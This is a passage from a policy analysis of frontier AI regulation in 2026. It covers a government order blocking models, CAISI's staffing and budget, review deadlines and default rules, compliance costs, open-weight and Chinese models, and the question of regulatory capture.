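Critics saw the order as an example of how arbitrarily a government can use the power to block a model. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon had then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports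 that a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon's measures against the company in August.

Sacks denied any connection with that dispute, and the treatment of OpenAI gives his denial some support. OpenAI was on good terms with the administration, yet officials restricted its model too once it reached a similar level. Anthropic had also invited concern by describing Mythos as too dangerous for general release. But even if officials were sincere, outsiders had no published standard to check the decision against. Lutnick later justified the administration's renewed trust in Anthropic by citing the company's obedience, which is a poor measure of whether its model is safe. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) quoted him in September: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side."

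The shutdown also did harm. Legion's developers could not do their jobs, and security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. The order was meant to improve safety, but it interrupted safety research because Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models. European politicians called for AI that a foreign government could not switch off. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might become less open with the government. Outside testers might also hesitate to report what they find, after one company's report led to everyone losing a product.

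### The case for writing the power into law

The same facts support a second reading. Trump's administration opposed heavy regulation and had just disclaimed mandatory licensing, but it blocked two models within ten days when officials became alarmed. Any government that thinks a model threatens national security will probably look for a law that lets it act. If AI legislation did not include the power to block models, officials would have to use older laws that contain no standards for AI.

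Rozenshtein therefore wanted Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) criticised the government for acting deal by deal, without a reliable way to measure the risk or an institution built to do so. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and it had published a proposal for such a law two days before the order.

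Discretion has some value because officials may learn of a danger that no list of tests anticipated, or have intelligence they cannot publish. If Amazon had found a universal jailbreak that criminals were already using, a month of hearings would have been far too slow. A statute can let officials act first, provided it requires them to show their evidence to an independent reviewer soon afterward.

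The details of such a law would determine whether it restrained anybody. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order could last 45 days with almost no court review, more than twice as long as the whole June episode.

A new law would also have to prevent officials from using export controls to take models offline. The FRONTIER Act would stop them from using other laws against a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick's stated reason was that foreign military intelligence might get the models. A future secretary could cite the same reason in a similar letter, unless Congress or a court first decided that using a model over the internet is not an export.

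## Whether regulators could review the evidence

The government's own model testers, who work at the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, had little influence on the June order. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the center seems to have tested the model days before the order, but cabinet members and White House advisers made the decision among themselves. A law requiring proof of safety would make such testers central to every release, and the government may not have enough of them.

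### Staff, money and powers

CAISI has about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, budgets about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads, plus roughly 30% more for other costs, outside contracts and computing. At those rates, $15 million pays for about 33 people.

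The administration has since renamed CAISI to CAISSI. The center's mandate rests on voluntary agreements with developers and covers only unclassified evaluations, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* from NIST, the standards institute that houses it. Even so, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

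| Body | People | Who pays | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | About 33, by the estimate above | Congress, plus a federal loan | None |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | More than three times CAISI's staff | British government | None |
| AI Office (EU) | 36 in the unit that evaluates models, in July | EU budget | Can demand access; the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
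| California | Staff of the emergency services office and the Attorney General | State budget | None under SB 53; can seek fines |
| New York | First full-time employee announced in September | Large developers | None over a dangerous model; can demand reports and seek fines |
| FDA (drugs) | Several thousand | Mostly drug companies' fees | No sale without approval |

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's $10 million appropriation at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, while Transformer, which counts the loan, says the British have almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80–90 million a year. The extra money seems to help the British institute find more weaknesses in models. Transformer points out that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Fable and Mythos list several weaknesses found by the British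 institute and none found by CAISI, although CAISI may have reported some privately.

CAISI also has problems that more funding would not fix. In April the White House removed its new director after four days, and the next one resigned within months. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer, though the center's website still features an assessment of a Chinese model released that month. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). Critics told ABC News that the center's findings could be toned down to suit the industry. Others thought that working closer to the president might bring the center more attention and funding.

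### What drug reviewers have

The FDA spends more than $2 billion a year on human drugs, and companies' fees cover roughly two-thirds of that. In fiscal 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data is about $4.7 million. For a new kind of drug, the agency can take up to 60 days to check that the application is complete, then aims to decide within ten months, or six for a priority drug. It approves around 50 novel drugs in a typical year.

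The comparison exaggerates the gap, because FDA staff also oversee clinical trials, inspect factories and monitor thousands of drugs already on sale. A frontier AI regulator would review perhaps 20 models a year from about five companies, but those companies would want an answer in weeks.

### How many reviewers a decision would take

American proposals include three different deadlines. Executive Order 14409 asks for up to 30 days of early access, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Senator Warner's September bill set a 45-day deadline, and S. 5616 allowed 90 days for each review.

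METR's reviews of Anthropic give some idea of how long the work takes:

- METR published its review of the sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 on 12 March, 29 days after the date on the version it first reviewed.
- METR (2026) finished its review of one section of the February risk report on 8 May, more than two months later.
- Jurkovic and colleagues published their review of the misalignment section 67 days after the August report came out. There were three of them.
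- METR published its review of the section on automated research after 83 days.

Only the first review would have met a 30-day deadline, with a day to spare. Each review covered one kind of risk, and no release was on hold until it finished.

Elapsed time is not the same as effort, so the estimate below needs some guesses. If the three authors of the misalignment review spent half their time on it, it took about 14 person-weeks. For the research review, six METR staff had nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Three weeks of full-time work by six people would be 18 person-weeks. The assumptions are:

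1. **Work per model: 100 person-weeks.** This allows 15 for each of four dangers (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, misalignment, and automated research), 25 for about 1,000 hours of attacks on the safeguards, and 15 for legal work and writing the decision.
2. **Releases: 20 a year.** By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had made at least ten in 2026. Anthropic's included Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 5, and versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos, counting each pair as one. OpenAI's included GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The estimate allows ten more for the other three companies.
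3. **Timing: random.** The agency has enough people to start every review at once on about 95% of days.
4. **Staff: reviewers only.** The figures leave out managers, support staff and holidays.

A review that takes *W* person-weeks needs 7*W*/*D* people to meet a deadline of *D* days. With *N* releases a year, an average of *N* × *D*/365 reviews are open at any time. A longer deadline means fewer people per review but more reviews open at once.

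| Deadline | People per review | Open reviews to plan for (20 releases a year) | Reviewers for 20 releases | Reviewers for 8 releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 24 | 4 | 96 | 48 |
| 45 days | 16 | 5 | 80 | 48 |
| 90 days | 8 | 9 | 72 | 32 |

The last column counts only models that are materially more capable than earlier ones. Of the ten named above, perhaps four qualify: Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Doubling that to cover all five companies gives eight. Confirming that the other twelve were minor updates might still take one more person, if each check took a month.

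The amount of work per model is the least certain figure here, and doubling it would double the staff needed. The assumption about timing is probably too optimistic, since rivals tend to release models at about the same time. For example, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. More staff also can't speed up a months-long study of novices, so the developer would have to finish it before the review period started.

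Even so, the agency would be fairly small. At IFP's figure of $350,000 per person, 96 reviewers would cost about $34 million a year and 32 would cost $11 million. CAISI could not do the larger job today, but Britain already spends more than twice what that job would cost.

### Who has to produce the evidence

The capacity objection applies at least as strongly to rules that put the burden of proof on the government as to proof of safety, its usual target. If officials had to show that the model with inconclusive virology results was dangerous before blocking it, they would need to run the study of novices themselves. Under a proof-of-safety rule, the developer pays for the study and officials judge it. IFP's cost estimates for a fully equipped CAISI give some idea of how much work this shifts: $24.6 million a year for developing tests and standards, and $13.7 million for running tests and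 monitoring the field.

Judging the evidence still takes skill. IFP notes that evaluators have to comb through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether the model failed a task or the question was flawed. In METR's study of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together, and an official with a checklist would not have done better. An agency without experts would tend to approve whatever looked thorough or refuse whatever it did not understand.

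Disclosure rules would also require people to review what companies submit. If five companies each published two reports a year as long as Anthropic's 186-page report, they would produce 1,860 pages. One careful person reading ten pages an hour could read them all in about five weeks, but checking whether they are true would take much longer. Anthropic's August report supports its rating of misalignment risk with eight main claims, several of which split into smaller ones, and an outsider can check few of them from the text. The report also includes a review by Anthropic's own model, Claude, which may help a short-staffed regulator find weak arguments but is hardly independent.

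Disclosure costs less to administer than proof of safety mainly because officials don't have to reach a decision. If they are expected to act on what they read, they need much the same experts as they would to review proof of safety.

### Money, pay and borrowed experts

The administration's request, set out in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, would raise CAISI's budget to $27 million and add 34 positions to the present 33 or so, for a total of about 67. That is close to the 72 reviewers needed to meet a 90-day deadline, but some of the new posts are administrative, and CAISI also has to study Chinese models and help write standards. NIST expects the increase to raise the number of published reports on frontier models from four to eight in 2027, and to twelve by 2029. The House may not fund the full increase. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that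 the House's draft gives NIST's laboratories slightly less than the administration requested.

In June, the House Science Committee approved a bill to write CAISI into law, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. According to Transformer, the bill authorizes $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. IFP thinks the center needs $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it.

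User fees would avoid the yearly argument over the budget. Raising $34 million from 20 releases would take a fee of $1.7 million per release, well under half of what a drug company pays per application. A developer with four releases a year would pay about $6.8 million, or 1.4% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large under SB 53. Fees helped the FDA review drugs faster. Congress introduced them in 1992, and its audit office later found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. In exchange, the agency accepted deadlines, which also create pressure to approve. An AI regulator should at least charge the same fee whether or not it approves a model.

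Pay may be a harder problem than the budget. Under NIST's request, most of its new scientists would earn between $143,913 and $169,279. IFP assumes $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale, and says senior researchers would need more, which existing exceptions to the pay rules allow. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. But the British institute advertised packages of up to about £145,000 in 2025, roughly the top of the American scale, and it has hired far more people. Researchers may accept lower pay if the job offers unusual access and some influence. CAISI currently offers little influence, so higher salaries alone might not fill its posts.

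Private evaluators can pay more than governments and already do some of the work. The four developers covered by METR's pilot, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, gave up the right to approve its publication. Apart from the question of independence, the difficulty is that private evaluators and governments recruit from the same small group of people. A licensing scheme would also need officials skilled enough to spot a bad evaluator.

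Better access would help the existing staff get more done. A regulator could place a few people inside each company, as METR has done at Anthropic, to read internal records without the company having to send out its secrets. Some of these staff would need security clearances, because the government's test of models' hacking abilities is classified. Government agencies also need better access to the models. According to IFP, the agency that protects American critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still could not use Mythos weeks after its release in April.

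### When the deadline passes

Every deadline needs a rule for what happens if the agency misses it. The rule can either allow the developer to release the model or block release until the agency decides. In a law that otherwise requires proof of safety, this choice can matter more than the wording of the standard.

Automatic release moves the burden of proof to the government, because officials must finish their work and object in time. OpenAI's proposal has this default and is weaker still, because its evaluator cannot object at all. If officials asked for a study of novices on day 20 of a 30-day review, the developer could wait ten days and release the model without it. Drug companies could wait out the FDA in the same way before 1962.

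An automatic hold leaves the burden of proof on the developer and also makes it bear the losses from the agency's delays. A company with excellent evidence could lose months of sales because a rival had submitted a model first. An official who disliked a company could also block its model by doing nothing, without having to give a reason.

With a staff of 33, both defaults work badly. If CAISI assigns 24 people to one review at a time and the other nine to its remaining duties, it can finish about 12 reviews a year. Suppose 20 models arrive at random times during the year. If those that arrive while the team is busy are released without review, about 12 of the 20 would go unreviewed. Under an automatic hold, eight models would be waiting at the end of the first year, and the last in line would wait about eight months.

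The FDA uses both defaults. A company may start testing a drug on people 30 days after filing its plan unless the agency objects, but it may not sell the drug without approval. An AI law could likewise let a developer give its model to vetted organisations once the deadline passed, but require approval for public release. It could also hold only models whose developers cannot rule out a dangerous ability, which would let minor updates through and bring the workload closer to the figures in the last column of the table.

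Either default needs protection against abuse. The review period should start only when the developer has submitted complete evidence, or companies could use it up by answering slowly. A hold should also have a time limit, after which the agency must explain to a judge why it still cannot decide.

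## Effects on innovation, small developers and open models

Opponents of frontier AI rules say the rules would hold back innovation. They argue that compliance is expensive, and that waiting for approval loses developers sales and keeps useful products from the public. They also argue that large companies can bear these burdens more easily than small ones, and that Chinese developers would take the customers. Developers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, cannot, they say, obey rules that assume a developer controls a model after its release. The evidence for these claims varies, and much of it comes from people with a stake in whether the rules pass.

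### What compliance costs

California's analysts estimated SB 53's cost to the state but not to developers. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) reported that the state's Department of Justice would need eight staff and about $2 million a year. The California Assembly Appropriations Committee (2025) gave the same figures for an earlier version that required outside audits, but did not say what developers would pay for the audits.

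In the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule requiring reports about large models and computing clusters, and predicted that companies would together spend 5,000 hours a year on them. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided this total among 15 companies, the most the department thought the rule would cover. Three trade groups whose members would have had to file the reports called the official figure much too low. Rinehart also asked three chatbots for estimates, and did the same for an early version of New York's bill in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025).

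The Future Society, an advocacy group that wanted strict rules, based its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) on the strictest draft of the Act then under negotiation. The analysis assumed that testing each model would require an outside evaluation and five extra staff for three to five months. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) examined a proposed ballot measure for a state commission that would certify frontier companies every year and could sometimes delay increases in a model's abilities.

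| Rule | Estimated cost to one developer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Federal reports proposed in 2024 | 333 hours a year | Official total, divided by Rinehart |
| The same reports | 280 to 1,140 hours in the first year | Chatbots, asked by Rinehart |
| RAISE Act, early version | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year | Chatbots, asked by Rinehart |
| EU testing, outside evaluation and documentation | About €1.4 million for a model trained with 10^26 operations | The Future Society |
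| Yearly certification in California | Assessments of up to 0.5% of revenue from California | California Legislative Analyst's Office |

These estimates are weak, but only a very large error would change the conclusion about disclosure. At $400 an hour, 2,810 hours cost about $1.1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large under SB 53. Companies have had to comply with SB 53 for most of a year, so they could settle much of the argument by publishing the hours they spent on compliance.

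The Future Society calculates that compliance costs 0.07% of the investment in a model trained with 10^26 operations. That percentage understates the burden, because the investment includes chips that a company can use again. *SB 53 FAQs* puts the cost of such a training run in the high tens of millions of dollars. The same compliance work would cost about 2% of an $80 million run. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates that training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 and will cost $1–3 billion by late 2027. By any of these measures, a company that can pay for the training can afford to comply.

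Demonstrating safety before release could cost much more. If a study of novices cost $20,000 per participant (an invented figure), then at the sample sizes calculated for S. 5616, detecting a rise in their success rate from 2% to 20% would cost about $1.8 million. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would cost about $152 million. The cost therefore depends mostly on how small a risk the regulator wants the developer to rule out.

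### What waiting costs

Delaying a release can cost a developer more than compliance paperwork does. If a new model would bring in $1 billion a year more than the one it replaces, a 90-day delay costs the developer about $250 million in lost revenue.

Society loses less than that, because some customers buy a rival's model and others keep using the old one. If a regulator holds every model for 90 days, the public is always 90 days behind, but developers can release as many models a year as before. The wait can still harm people, as it did patients when American approval of new heart drugs lagged, and security teams when the June order took away a tool for finding flaws.

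### Late launches in Europe

Privacy or competition law was the main cause of the best-known delays to AI launches in Europe, which critics of EU regulation often cite. Google offered its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information. In June 2024 Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe because the same regulator objected to its plan to train models on people's posts. That month Apple said it would hold back several features, including its Apple Intelligence tools, because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to open up to rivals.

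The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, so they could not have directly caused these delays, though companies may have held back partly because they expected the Act. When Meta withheld models that process images from European customers in 2024, it blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, which could mean several laws. These explanations come from the companies, and a company that is fighting a law has a reason to blame it for a delay. Comparing launch dates for frontier models inside and outside the EU since August 2025 would be a better test of the Act.

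### Which companies the thresholds reach

Fixed compliance costs fall more heavily on small developers. According to The Future Society, compliance costs 1.34% of the investment in a model trained with 10^24 operations, about 19 times the share for a model trained with 100 times as much computing. A law that covered the smaller model would favor big companies.

American legislators set their thresholds much higher. When SB 53 became law, its thresholds covered only three models, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Davis Wright Tremaine explain that New York's law places no duties on companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models. CSIS point out that SB 1047, by contrast, would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power.

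Hodan Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, warned that a threshold based on computing power could miss highly capable models and burden open-source projects. The first problem has already appeared, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models reportedly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, suggests also covering any model that scores high enough on official tests of dangerous abilities. This would catch efficient models, but a small developer might have to run the tests to find out whether the law applied to it.

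The second problem will grow as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves every two years, a training run that costs $80 million today will cost $10 million in six years, which many more companies could afford. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, and the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold.

For a small developer that does fall under an approval rule, waiting for approval is a bigger threat than the paperwork. A start-up that spends $20 million a month and has no other product would spend $60 million during a 90-day review, while a large company could keep selling its previous model. An agency that wanted to protect competition would have to review newcomers quickly or let them sell to a few vetted customers while they waited.

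### Open-weight models under each kind of rule

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model privately, and nobody can recall the copies.

Open developers can meet most disclosure duties because they can publish a plan and test results. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut a model down. Incident reporting works less well for open models, since the developer may never hear how people used them. In the EU, open-source models are exempt from the Code's documentation rules, but interface, a European think tank, explains that the exemption ends if a model poses a systemic risk. The Commission's power to recall a model would also achieve little once people had downloaded it.

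Open models can't be recalled after release, which is a strong argument for requiring proof of safety first. If a company finds and fixes a serious flaw in a hosted model after two weeks, the public is at risk for 1/130 as long as it would be if an open model with the same flaw stayed useful to attackers for five years. Some bills already treat open release as a separate decision. The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act lists publishing a model's weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, would ban open-source release by a developer that had not complied with government testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

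However, proof is much harder for an open model. The developer cannot rely on monitoring, access limits or refusal training, because a user can remove or avoid all of them. It has to make the inability argument in its most demanding form, showing that the model could not cause serious harm however anyone modified it, even with tools invented later. The developer of the model with inconclusive virology results might persuade a regulator to approve a hosted version with strong safeguards, but it could not make that case for releasing the weights. A proof-of-safety rule would probably end open releases of the most capable models while still allowing weaker ones.

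Developers may be able to narrow this gap by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. In 2025 researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute removed texts about biological threats from a model's training data. The model then resisted extensive retraining meant to restore the knowledge, but it could still use such information if a prompt supplied it. The method might work less well for a more capable model, which could infer more of the missing knowledge.

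An open developer may also argue that its model adds little risk because people can already download one just as dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would limit this defence. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, unless the only other source is another AI model. This would prevent developers from using one dangerous release to justify the next, but it could also keep an American model off the market while an equally dangerous Chinese one remained available.

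### What American rules would do about Chinese models

American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely. In a joint report with the House's China committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that low cost, easy customization and near-frontier performance were driving adoption, and that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative. Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimates that replacing one of its models could take six months.

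No American law required proof of safety while this happened, so strict American safety rules did not cause it. But a rule that made open releases harder would work against efforts to build an American alternative. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)).

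A duty on developers would be hard to enforce against a Chinese company that uploads a model for free and has no American office. Alibaba would have more to lose by ignoring it, because its shares trade in New York. The government could more easily restrict American users, for instance by barring federal contractors from using the models. But officials would struggle to find out who was using them. Airbnb and DoorDash run the models without paying the developers, so there are no purchases to trace. A rule for businesses also wouldn't stop a terrorist who had downloaded the files.

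The safety benefit of an American rule therefore depends on how far the best downloadable models trail the leading American ones. If the gap is eight months, preventing attackers from using a dangerous ability in American models gives defenders about eight months to prepare, for example by fixing software or improving the screening of DNA orders. The rule achieves little without an international agreement if the gap closes.

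The House committees' findings also weaken the claim that American delays would mainly help China. The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. If so, holding back an American model would also slow the companies that copy it. But the committees' chairmen want the government to act against such copying, so they have a reason to emphasise it.

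### Whether leading companies want rules that protect them

Critics accuse leading AI companies of backing strict rules to shut out competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller developers, and that start-ups were among its most important customers.

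The proposals are better evidence than either statement. A company trying to shut out start-ups would want low financial thresholds and slow licensing. Anthropic's June framework sets high financial thresholds that would exempt most start-ups, and its October draft would have made any company's models, including Anthropic's own, harder to block. OpenAI opposed SB 1047. This looks more like companies trying to limit their own burdens than trying to keep out small rivals.

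The accusation is more plausible for open-weight models. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their best models and keep the weights private. A rule that no open frontier model could satisfy would remove some of their cheapest competition and leave their own business intact. Such a rule deserves close examination, but the danger of releasing weights that can't be recalled is still real.

Opponents of regulation, including investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, also have a stake in the outcome. Most registered opponents of SB 53 were business groups such as TechNet and CalChamber.

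### Whether credible review could help the industry

Good review could also increase demand for AI. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that when buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, they offer too little for the good ones, and honest sellers may leave the market. A credible inspection fixes this problem. Hospitals, banks and governments might buy more AI if a reviewer they trusted had examined it, and insurers might offer cheaper cover.

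Official safety approval may not do much to increase business adoption. Airbnb and DoorDash adopted Chinese models without it because the models were cheap and worked well. A certificate about catastrophic risk would also be little help to a business judging whether a model gives its customers correct answers. Developers may benefit more from avoiding disasters and sudden shutdowns. Boeing lost more than $20 billion after the 737 MAX crashes, far more than a better review would have cost.

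Review can raise trust only if it is thorough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for audits based on deep, secure access to information that companies do not publish. Companies resist such access because it could expose trade secrets. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho tested whether auditors could manage with less access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, how much of a model's internals it could see, and how many questions it could ask.

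Auditors measuring whether a model treated two groups differently benefited more from extra questions and computing power than from access to the model's internals. But that access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in the model's answer to a different question. The results suggest that a company could sometimes protect its secrets by giving auditors more data and computing power instead of access to the internals, but not when auditors need to check whether the company is cheating. Most of the audited models were small classifiers, so the results may not carry over to frontier models.
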